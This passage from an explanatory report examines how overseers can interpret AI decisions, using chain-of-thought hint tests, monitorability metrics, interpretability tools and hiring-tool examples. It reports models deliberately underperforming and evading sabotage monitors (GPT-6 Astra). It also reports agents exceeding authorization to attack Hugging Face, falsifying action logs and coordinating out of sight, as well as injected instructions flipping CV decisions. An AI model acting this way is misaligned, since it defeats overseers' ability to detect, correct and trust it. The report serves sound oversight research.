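| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.84 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

DiCE's lowest rating reflects a problem described above, since its counterfactuals can change from one run to the next.

Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that a method's ratings are meaningful only in comparison with those of other methods, and that a high score doesn't prove compliance. They also report that ChatGPT drafted the ratings and that they changed every one after consulting the literature. Varying the legal weights by up to 0.2 didn't alter the rankings, but this doesn't test the ratings, on which everything else depends. Because the ratings are divided by 5, a method gets 0.2 for a property it doesn't have at all.

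More seriously, the ranking rates each method without considering the model it explains. SHAP gets full marks for identifying the features that matter, despite its poor results in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments. Günther and colleagues' theorems show that whether a SHAP value or a counterfactual supports an overseer's conclusion depends on the model, and a single mark for SHAP can't reflect that. The ranking also excludes readable models used to make the predictions, so a bank consulting it won't see the option of replacing its model with a scorecard.

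## Written reasoning and self-explanations from language models

A language model that ranks job applicants can also write a reason for each ranking. A recruiter overseeing it might read: "Second of 40. Strong backend experience, but no evidence of the required security certificate." She can understand this without knowing statistics, and she can check the claim about the certificate by opening the CV. She will find it much harder to tell whether the missing certificate kept the applicant from first place. The model wrote the explanation the way it writes all text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. This favours plausible reasons, which may not be the ones that determined the ranking.

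### Where the text comes from

A model's chain of thought is the intermediate text it writes before its answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next one, so the chain of thought can affect the answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, usually by rewarding correct results. A reasoning model reviewing 40 CVs could write many pages of notes.

Few recruiters would see those notes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally show users of their commercial models a summary of the chain of thought, typically written by a second model. The summary can be inaccurate even when the chain of thought itself explains the answer well. Users of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can usually read the original.

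If the recruiter asks the tool afterwards why the applicant came second, the ranking is already part of the model's input, and the model writes an explanation that fits it. No step in this process measures how the ranking depends on the certificate, though even a crude feature attribution would try to.

An agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, also leaves a log of its actions. Overseers can't tell from the log why an agent ranked job candidates as it did, but they can use it to show that a stated reason is false. For example, if the agent says it compared 40 CVs but the log lists only 25 opened files, it didn't compare all 40.

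| Text | What produces it | When | What users usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model | Before the answer | The original with open-weight models, seldom with commercial ones |
| Summary of it | Usually a second model | During or after the reasoning | The standard display in commercial products |
| Requested explanation | The model | After the answer | The full text |
| Action log | The software around the agent | During the task | Often a shortened list of steps |

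A hiring tool may also request a score and a reason in a single reply, and their order matters. A reason that comes before the score is a short chain of thought, but if the score comes first, the model has already fixed it before writing the reason. The recruiter's screen can look the same in both cases.

### The hint test

To find out whether written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer, researchers plant a cue and measure its effect:

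1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as "My supervisor thinks it's C."
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer switches to C.
4. They count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the cue.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions, switches to the suggested answer in 200, and mentions the supervisor in 50 of those 200, a rate of 25%. In the other 150, its reasoning presents the suggested answer as if it followed from the subject matter alone.

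The calculation assumes that the cue caused every switch. If 40 of the 200 answers would have changed to C when the researchers repeated the question without the cue, the cue accounts for about 160 switches, and the rate could be as high as 50 / 160, or 31%. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a mention. For example, "The supervisor suggests C, but I'll work it out myself" refers to the cue but denies its influence.

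*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the history of these tests. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, adding cues such as a suggested answer or example questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but their explanations didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the same study's result as less than 20%, presumably because the rate varied between settings. Chen and colleagues also found that models that had learned to exploit cues during reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind reasoning models, acknowledged the cues in their chains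 of thought less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine model families. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, enough for one run without a cue and one with each of the six cues. Cues changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of these runs in which the chain of thought acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged sycophancy cues, such as an answer the user favours, in 53.9% of the runs those cues changed, one of the lowest rates among the six cues. A recruiter might supply such a cue unintentionally by adding "I liked this one" to a file.

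These figures are higher than most from 2025, but that doesn't prove that models have improved. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so two studies' rates can differ partly because they classify cases differently.

Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of chains of thought, compared with about 28.6% of answer texts. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the cue's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. The gap may instead arise because answers are short and leave out most of what came before. Either way, a recruiter who sees only the answer will miss many influences that appear in the chain of thought.

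Omissions can also be selective. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%.

A low rate shows that a chain of thought is not a complete list of influences. Researchers dispute whether it also shows that the written steps are false. If a supervisor suggests answer C, a model might look for arguments for C and then choose C because of those arguments. Its text would omit the suggestion but describe the rest correctly. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) cites another 2026 paper, which argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The citing study also found that faithfulness depends on where and how a cue reaches the model, which is another reason not to treat any single percentage as a fixed property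 of a model.

### When the model needs the written steps

The main defence of chains of thought is that hint tests make it too easy for a model to leave the hint out of its written reasoning. A model can use the cue "it's C" without writing anything down. If the cue gave the answer as letter number 17 × 23 − 388, a model that couldn't do the calculation in one step would have to write it out, and a reader would see it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) credits Emmons and colleagues, and Von Arx and a co-author, with finding in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well.

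Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by altering the text. As Young recounts, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, added mistakes and paraphrased them, then checked whether the answers changed. If an answer stays the same after the last two thirds of the reasoning are removed, the missing part didn't produce it. The answers depended heavily on the text in some tasks and much less in others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also inserts errors and follows their effects, and concludes that the difficulty of the task affects how much the text matters.

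On easy tasks, a long and sensible chain of thought may contribute nothing to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models can continue writing long after settling on an answer and call such reasoning "performative". It also points out that most tests evaluate a whole response, not the function of individual steps, so a reader may misidentify the decisive sentence even when the chain of thought as a whole affects the answer.

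Ranking CVs probably involves both kinds of task. A model can give a CV a score of 72 without writing any steps, so the recruiter can't rely much on the argument from necessity when judging an explanation of an overall score. Adding up an applicant's experience across ten overlapping jobs is harder to do in one step. If the model writes out that calculation, the text is more likely to reflect how it got the total, and the recruiter can check the sum.

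### What monitorability measures

Monitorability is how well a reader can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought or other observable traces. It is a less demanding standard than faithfulness because the text only has to help the reader answer a particular question.

Suppose testers run a hiring model on 200 CVs and find, by changing the postcodes, that the postcode affected the score in 100 cases. A monitor, usually another language model, reads each chain of thought and judges whether the postcode had an influence. It detects the influence in 80 of those 100 cases and wrongly reports an influence in 10 of the other 100, so its sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity is 0.9. *Monitoring Monitorability*, in which OpenAI researchers published a set of such tests in December 2025, multiplies the two numbers, which gives 0.72 here. A monitor that reported an influence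 every time would score 0, because its sensitivity would be 1 but its specificity would be 0.

Some of the OpenAI tests change the input in this way. Others check whether a monitor can identify the method a model used, or a property of its output such as deliberate sabotage. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did better than those given only the model's actions, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor.

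Written reasoning can be unfaithful and still monitorable. Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a monitor could use length to detect the cue's influence. Conversely, Meek and colleagues, whose work Young describes, found that models can appear faithful but remain hard to monitor because their reasoning omits key factors.

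A high monitorability score is weaker evidence for a recruiter than for a company that runs automated monitors. The score is an average over many cases in which a monitor checks for a property someone specified in advance, whereas the recruiter reads one text and may not suspect that postcodes matter.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated-looking text, and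 infers that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument from necessity.

OpenAI gives two reasons not to overinterpret the decline. The findings come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. However, if the flags depended partly on reading chains of thought, some of the improvement could reflect behaviour that became harder to detect.

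The decline also appears outside tests that encourage evasion. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, the technical report that accompanies the model, as finding decreases on its standard evaluations. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the card's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". Because monitorability is lower at most lengths, shorter outputs can't fully explain the decline.

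According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which data pass through the same layers repeatedly, so that more of the computation can happen without written text. Outside experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until models' reasoning steps became completely opaque, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought. Tools that read a model's internal workings are the obvious candidates.

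If the provider of a hiring tool replaces the underlying language model, the deployer can't rely on tests of the old model's reasoning to judge how informative the new model's reasoning is.

### What investigators learned from 1,300 transcripts

Investigators can learn a good deal from written reasoning when they have enough of it and can compare it with other records. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*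 (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with original chains of thought.

The findings about what the agents did are the firmest, because the investigators could check the board's messages against the agents' transcripts. They took a random sample of 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the actions that posted them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing. The action logs weren't fully reliable, because in about 7% of the transcripts agents had falsified some entries to show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

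Unlike the agents' actions, their chains of thought could show whether they had misunderstood their limits. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found similar statements across multiple runs, and found no case in which an agent concluded in its reasoning that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. This evidence is fairly strong, though it comes from automated searches of samples of 10 to 30 transcripts.

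METR's conclusion that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the program that scored the tasks is plausible but much less certain than the sequence of events. AI agents classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The classifiers found an interest in the scoring program in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. They named the scoring program as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to inspect these classifications carefully and believes that the two motives were often hard to separate.

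Many agents also planned around the assumption that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented such a check. The investigators could see from the chains of thought why the agents tried to falsify their logs, but they needed information from OpenAI to learn that the assumption was false.

Even this investigation relied mostly on summaries. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between datasets. In another case, an agent in the attack had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6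 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it misrepresented some of what it read. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public report to at most thirty original excerpts from chains of thought, and the report paraphrases others.

METR observed that the agents were interested in falsifying logs but didn't seem interested in manipulating their chains of thought. It suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought. If so, the chains of thought were informative partly because of how OpenAI trained the models, and other models' reasoning may be less informative.

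### The recruiter and the fluent reason

A recruiter using an AI tool has a few sentences about each applicant, perhaps a minute to read them, and usually no record besides the CV. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examine what the AI Act requires from the tool's provider when the tool uses another company's language model, in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They worked with a bank's compliance and software teams to turn the Act's technical requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions.

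Their question on Article 14(4)(c) is what information and tools enable overseers to interpret outputs properly. Their examples are feature importance, counterfactuals, and examples and counterexamples, but not reasons written by the model itself.

The explanations a provider can offer depend on its access to the model. With a closed model, it can run outside tests, for example by removing details from CVs and recording how the scores change. With an open model, it can also apply feature attribution to the numbers the model uses to represent the text. The company behind a closed model has to give the tool's provider only high-level documentation, while more detailed information goes to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Under Article 25(4) of the Act, the two companies should cover the rest in a written agreement, but the AI Office has not yet published the voluntary model terms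 for such agreements. Punzi and colleagues haven't yet tested their questions with users, so it is unknown whether recruiters better interpret tools from providers who answer them.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) provides evidence that a fluent reason can hide what decided a model's choice. The study tested four language models on 210 artificial CVs for 14 jobs. When comparing two CVs, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. Two, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the weaker CV more than half the time when it came second. A reason that praises the winner's experience would look equally convincing whether experience or position had decided the comparison.

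A yes/no recommendation from these models can hide large differences, as the bank's label "refuse" does. MiniMax-M3 gave one CV for a software engineering job an average score of 72.0 over 20 runs. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, but the model still recommended the applicant every time it gave a yes/no answer.

Roy and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions and reasons agreed with the CVs, both in ordinary use and when a user's message or a CV contained an improper instruction to change the result. They examined 2,191 pairs of assessments. In 93 pairs, the decision changed as the instruction demanded, and all 93 justifications had new problems. In one example, the model recommended an applicant it had previously rejected and changed its assessment of a required qualification from "not met" to "met". Of the 2,098 pairs with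 unchanged decisions, only 8 had new problems.

When an improper instruction reverses a decision, an honest account of the CV can't support the new outcome. The justification therefore has to contradict either the CV or the decision, which makes the result less surprising than it looks. The result is still useful to an overseer, who can see such contradictions by reading the CV alongside the justification. Roy and colleagues stress that they check only whether the justification is visibly consistent with the CV and the decision, and they leave open whether such records help human reviewers catch errors. A justification can pass this check without reflecting what happened inside the model.

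The recruiter can therefore check the stated reason, "no evidence of the required security certificate", against the CV. If the certificate is on page two, the reason is wrong and she has grounds to distrust the ranking. If the CV lacks it, the reason is accurate, but she doesn't yet know whether the missing certificate affected the ranking. To find out, she or the provider can add the certificate to a copy of the CV and rerun the ranking several times, with the CVs in different orders.

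## Tools that read a model's internal workings

Rerunning the ranking with the certificate added can show the recruiter whether the certificate matters, but not what the model computed to reach its answer. Researchers who have the model can study that computation directly, because every step consists of numbers, called activations. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each token. Each layer reads these lists and adds to them. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each list separately. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns each token's list into a score for every possible next token.

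Anyone with the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training) can record all of this. Understanding it is harder, because no single number means "certificate missing". According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), one neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, probably in part because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

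### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and gives a score for one property. To build one, developers collect texts with and without the property, run them through the model and record the activations h at a chosen layer. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for texts with the property and close to 0 for the others. Running the probe costs very little, since the model computes h anyway.

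In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a probe that detects harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. To make the task hard, they included some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get round a model's safety training, and some harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They trained the probe on about 4,000 prompts and tested it on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Its AUROC on the test prompts was about 0.999, which means it almost always scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one.

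A probe can also learn the wrong property. In an early version of the DeepMind data, only the harmless examples contained questions, and the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe could have done well on that data by detecting question marks, and a test on similar data would not have revealed the problem.

An accurate probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not whether the model uses it. For example, a probe may detect an applicant's gender in a hiring model's activations because her CV mentions it, even if gender has no effect on her score. To find out whether gender affects the score, developers have to alter the activations along the direction the probe found and see whether the score changes.

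### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what somebody has thought of labelling. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a concept people recognise. In the standard form, the SAE computes the feature values f and the reconstruction ĥ as

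f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The left-hand term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The right-hand term, an L1 penalty, favours solutions with few active features, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The penalty distorts the result. This is one reason Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed a different design in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, 3 and 1, and the SAE has one feature for each. With λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the features are 2.75 and 0.75, so both look weaker than they are. With λ = 2, it is lowest at 2 and 0, and the weaker concept disappears from the list. What the features miss remains in the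 reconstruction error, h − ĥ, which nobody can label.

Researchers, or a language model working for them, label each feature by reading the texts in which it is most active and writing a short description. The description may be too broad. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, looked for a feature meaning "the next word is *during*" in a closely related tool. They wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word, and no feature was active in all twelve. They also describe features that leave out some cases of a general concept, such as one for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". If that feature were labeled only "U.S. cities", an overseer who saw that it was inactive could wrongly conclude that a text about New York mentioned no American city.

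Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on the same task as their probe. They expected a classifier using only a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns and so cope better with unfamiliar prompts. However, a classifier using one feature couldn't fit even the training examples, and one using about 20 features fitted them but did worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on the new prompts, by 0.04 to 0.05, when it read the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the SAE had lost relevant information.

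The team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* similarly found that adding SAEs to combinations of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and SAEs recovered 9% of those features.

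These results don't rule out better SAEs. Smith and colleagues point out that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could lose to a probe. SAEs also helped them find the question-mark problem, which they might otherwise have missed. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such errors too. The forum post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* says it is reasonable to pursue a promising idea for improving SAEs, but that this is different from believing current ones are good.

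### An attribution graph, from prompt to conclusion

Probes and SAEs describe activations at one point in the model. An attribution graph shows how features influenced one another, and through them the output, on a single prompt. The graph describes a version of the model in which Ameisen and colleagues have replaced the MLP layers with a trained substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, whose features are easier to label than neurons. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. On its own, such a substitute matches the original only roughly. In a test that left out easy predictions, the best one for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original half of the time.

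For a given prompt, the researchers therefore add "error nodes" that make up the difference, and they hold the attention patterns fixed. The output now matches the original exactly. The direct influence of feature s on feature t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection between them. The influences on a feature add up to its total input. The full graph can have millions of connections, so software removes the weakest parts, typically cutting the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

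One of the graphs Lindsey and colleagues published concerns a medical question. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and mildly raised liver enzymes. The question is which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "visual disturbances", and its next most likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt doesn't name.

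In the graph, features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activate a group of features that the researchers labelled "preeclampsia" because they respond to texts about the condition. This group activates features for further signs of preeclampsia, including the two likely answers. Other features represent disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder, which could also explain the pain.

To test this account, the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for preeclampsia's symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disorders.

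| Claim | Basis | What the intervention adds |
|---|---|---|
| These features stand for preeclampsia | Texts that activate them | Supports it: without them, the answer no longer fits preeclampsia |
| They affect the answer | Connections in the graph | Confirms it in the original model |
| Pregnancy contributed most, then blood pressure | Strength of the connections | Nothing, since the test left both unchanged |
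| The model also represented a gallbladder disorder | Labels on other features | Supports it: the new answer fits that diagnosis |

Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they couldn't adjust their explanation to fit the results. They also warn that some effects on other features agree with the graph by construction, and they regard changes in the model's output as the most important check.

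Replacing features can provide more specific evidence than suppressing them. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin", and the graph shows an intermediate step for Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Damaging the model could produce many wrong answers, but is unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state. The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route is not the whole explanation.

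A doctor reading the preeclampsia answer would learn little from the graph, because the model's written rationale already names the condition. The graph is more revealing in another published case, in which a 45-year-old man has fatigue, mild shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and the model suggests asking about chest pain. Its rationale lists his symptoms as possible signs of heart failure and explains that chest pain could indicate an acute coronary problem. In the graph, the features for the acute problem get only weak input from his symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or simply favoured a question about something life-threatening.

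### Where the graphs fail

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Fixed attention patterns are one cause of failure. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended and gave three options, of which (B) was 1945. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the text after "(b)", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The model did this through attention, and the method records what information attention moved but not why. The graph for a language model choosing between "approve" and "refuse" could easily have the same gap.

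Error nodes can also hide the important step. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal back to its source. The forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* adds that error nodes often carry a considerable share of the influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts. An overseer is most likely to want an explanation in these cases.

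The substitute may also reach the right output by a different route from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found a good but far from perfect correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence on another feature in the graph and the effect of switching it off in the original model. Differences between the two models grew from layer to layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates one cause of such mismatches in a toy model whose workings are known. The transcoder can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations, and the usual penalties for having many active features encourage this. The graph would then predict the behaviour correctly but leave out the intermediate steps, such as a diagnosis, that a doctor would most want to see.

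The graphs may still be useful without a full explanation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* found that a classifier trained on the structure of such graphs could predict errors in a model's reasoning. Changing individual features corrected some errors, which is evidence that the patterns the classifier used were not coincidences. However, the patterns differed between kinds of task, so a deployer couldn't assume that an error detector developed on arithmetic would work on medical questions.

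### Turning activations into words

An older method, the logit lens, takes activations from a middle layer and applies the model's final calculation to them, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. It often gives nonsense in earlier layers, which don't represent information in the same way as the last one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference with the "Jacobian lens". For each layer ℓ, they measure how a small change in the activations at token t affects the final activations at that token and every later token t′, and average the results over positions and 1,000 prompts:

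J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Researchers multiply a new activation by J and then apply the model's final calculation. This produces a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later, on average across contexts.

While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. For a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". During some safety evaluations, it included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the corresponding activations, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had not shown before. This last result is the most informative because the intervention connects the words to the model's behaviour.

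Gurnee and colleagues call the method approximate and incomplete. Its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its word lists are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. The words can also be ambiguous. A word like "trick" might refer to something the model is reading rather than something it is about to do, since the lens has shown a model internally flagging suspicious search results as an attack.

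Two newer tools explain activations in sentences, which are far easier to read than a list of features. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as "What is the model planning?" A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation. In both cases a second model writes the text, which can be fluent but wrong, like any other explanation from a language model.

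### Tests on planted and natural behaviours

Nobody knows the true explanation for most of what a language model does, so researchers often test these tools on behaviours they have planted. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained it further not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each version and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

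The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading the model's internal workings. It used a helper model to write many text openings, which the suspect model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations helped mainly with versions that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. For these versions, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. For versions that had learned from example conversations, it stayed at about 34%. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit with any type.

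Some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately, but the agent did no better with them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it used them too little, couldn't pick out the relevant results, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. More information from inside a model doesn't always lead to a better interpretation, even when the investigator can read it very quickly.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours that models showed without special training. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 answers. The code's parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model, since the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

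They then gave another AI agent the original exchange and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. In some runs, the agent could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE up to five times. None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions overall, and this was true for models from three companies. Some individual predictions improved, but these gains were offset by cases in which the tool's output missed the relevant information or was misleading.

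The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder stated the connection for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the tools did better with planted behaviours. A planted secret often shows up as a concept that is out of place, such as a hidden word that appears nowhere in the conversation. In natural cases, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, and reading the activations only confirms that the model represents it.

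The study's limits leave some room to defend the tools. The agent wasn't allowed to alter activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment it had to predict. It also had no attribution graphs, and some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. But running the experiment is usually the better option for an overseer anyway. A complete investigation, with 5 to 15 altered prompts, cost about $1 to $2 and needed no access to the model's internals.

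Auditors can also train the suspect model briefly on a small, fixed set of examples while changing only a few of its parameters. According to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning (2026)*, this can reveal hidden behaviours even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. The evidence comes from controlled settings, and nobody has yet compared the method properly with other auditing tools.

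### What auditors can conclude

Optimists can answer that altered prompts don't settle some questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. No simple edit to the prompt will isolate that recognition, and the model's output may not mention it, so reading activations is one of the few ways to look for it. Optimists also argue that a tool too unreliable to prove anything can still suggest hypotheses worth testing.

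Sceptics doubt that these tools have revealed much that simpler methods could not. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a model's strange behaviour. They found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four from a description of the behaviour alone. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Smith and colleagues argue that if sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a big advance, it should not be so hard to find realistic tasks on which they beat simpler methods.

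Both sides can accept that finding a problem is much more informative than finding none. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and the audit tools would detect it 30% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A detection would raise that chance to 100%, but a clean audit would lower it only to about 7% (0.07 / 0.97). Lindsey and colleagues say they might get lucky and catch a problem with their own method, but there is a very significant likelihood that they would miss one, so a clean result should change an auditor's mind only slightly.

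Developers nevertheless use such tools before they release models. Karvonen and colleagues describe Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), which report using interpretability tools to look for signs that the models recognised evaluations, reasoned about how they were being graded or had negative emotions, without writing any of this down. No independent evidence could confirm the results, and most of the examples came with warnings about how far to trust the tools. A deployer who reads about such an audit in a system card should therefore look for the intervention or other test behind each finding.

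### Why the tools seldom reach overseers

In all of these studies and audits, the people using the tools are researchers or AI developers, not deployers. Access is the most basic obstacle for deployers. The free program *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs and lets users alter features, but it needs the model itself and transcoders already trained for it. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could use it. But if the recruiter's hiring tool sends CVs to another company's closed model, neither the recruiter's company nor the tool's provider can use *circuit-tracer*.

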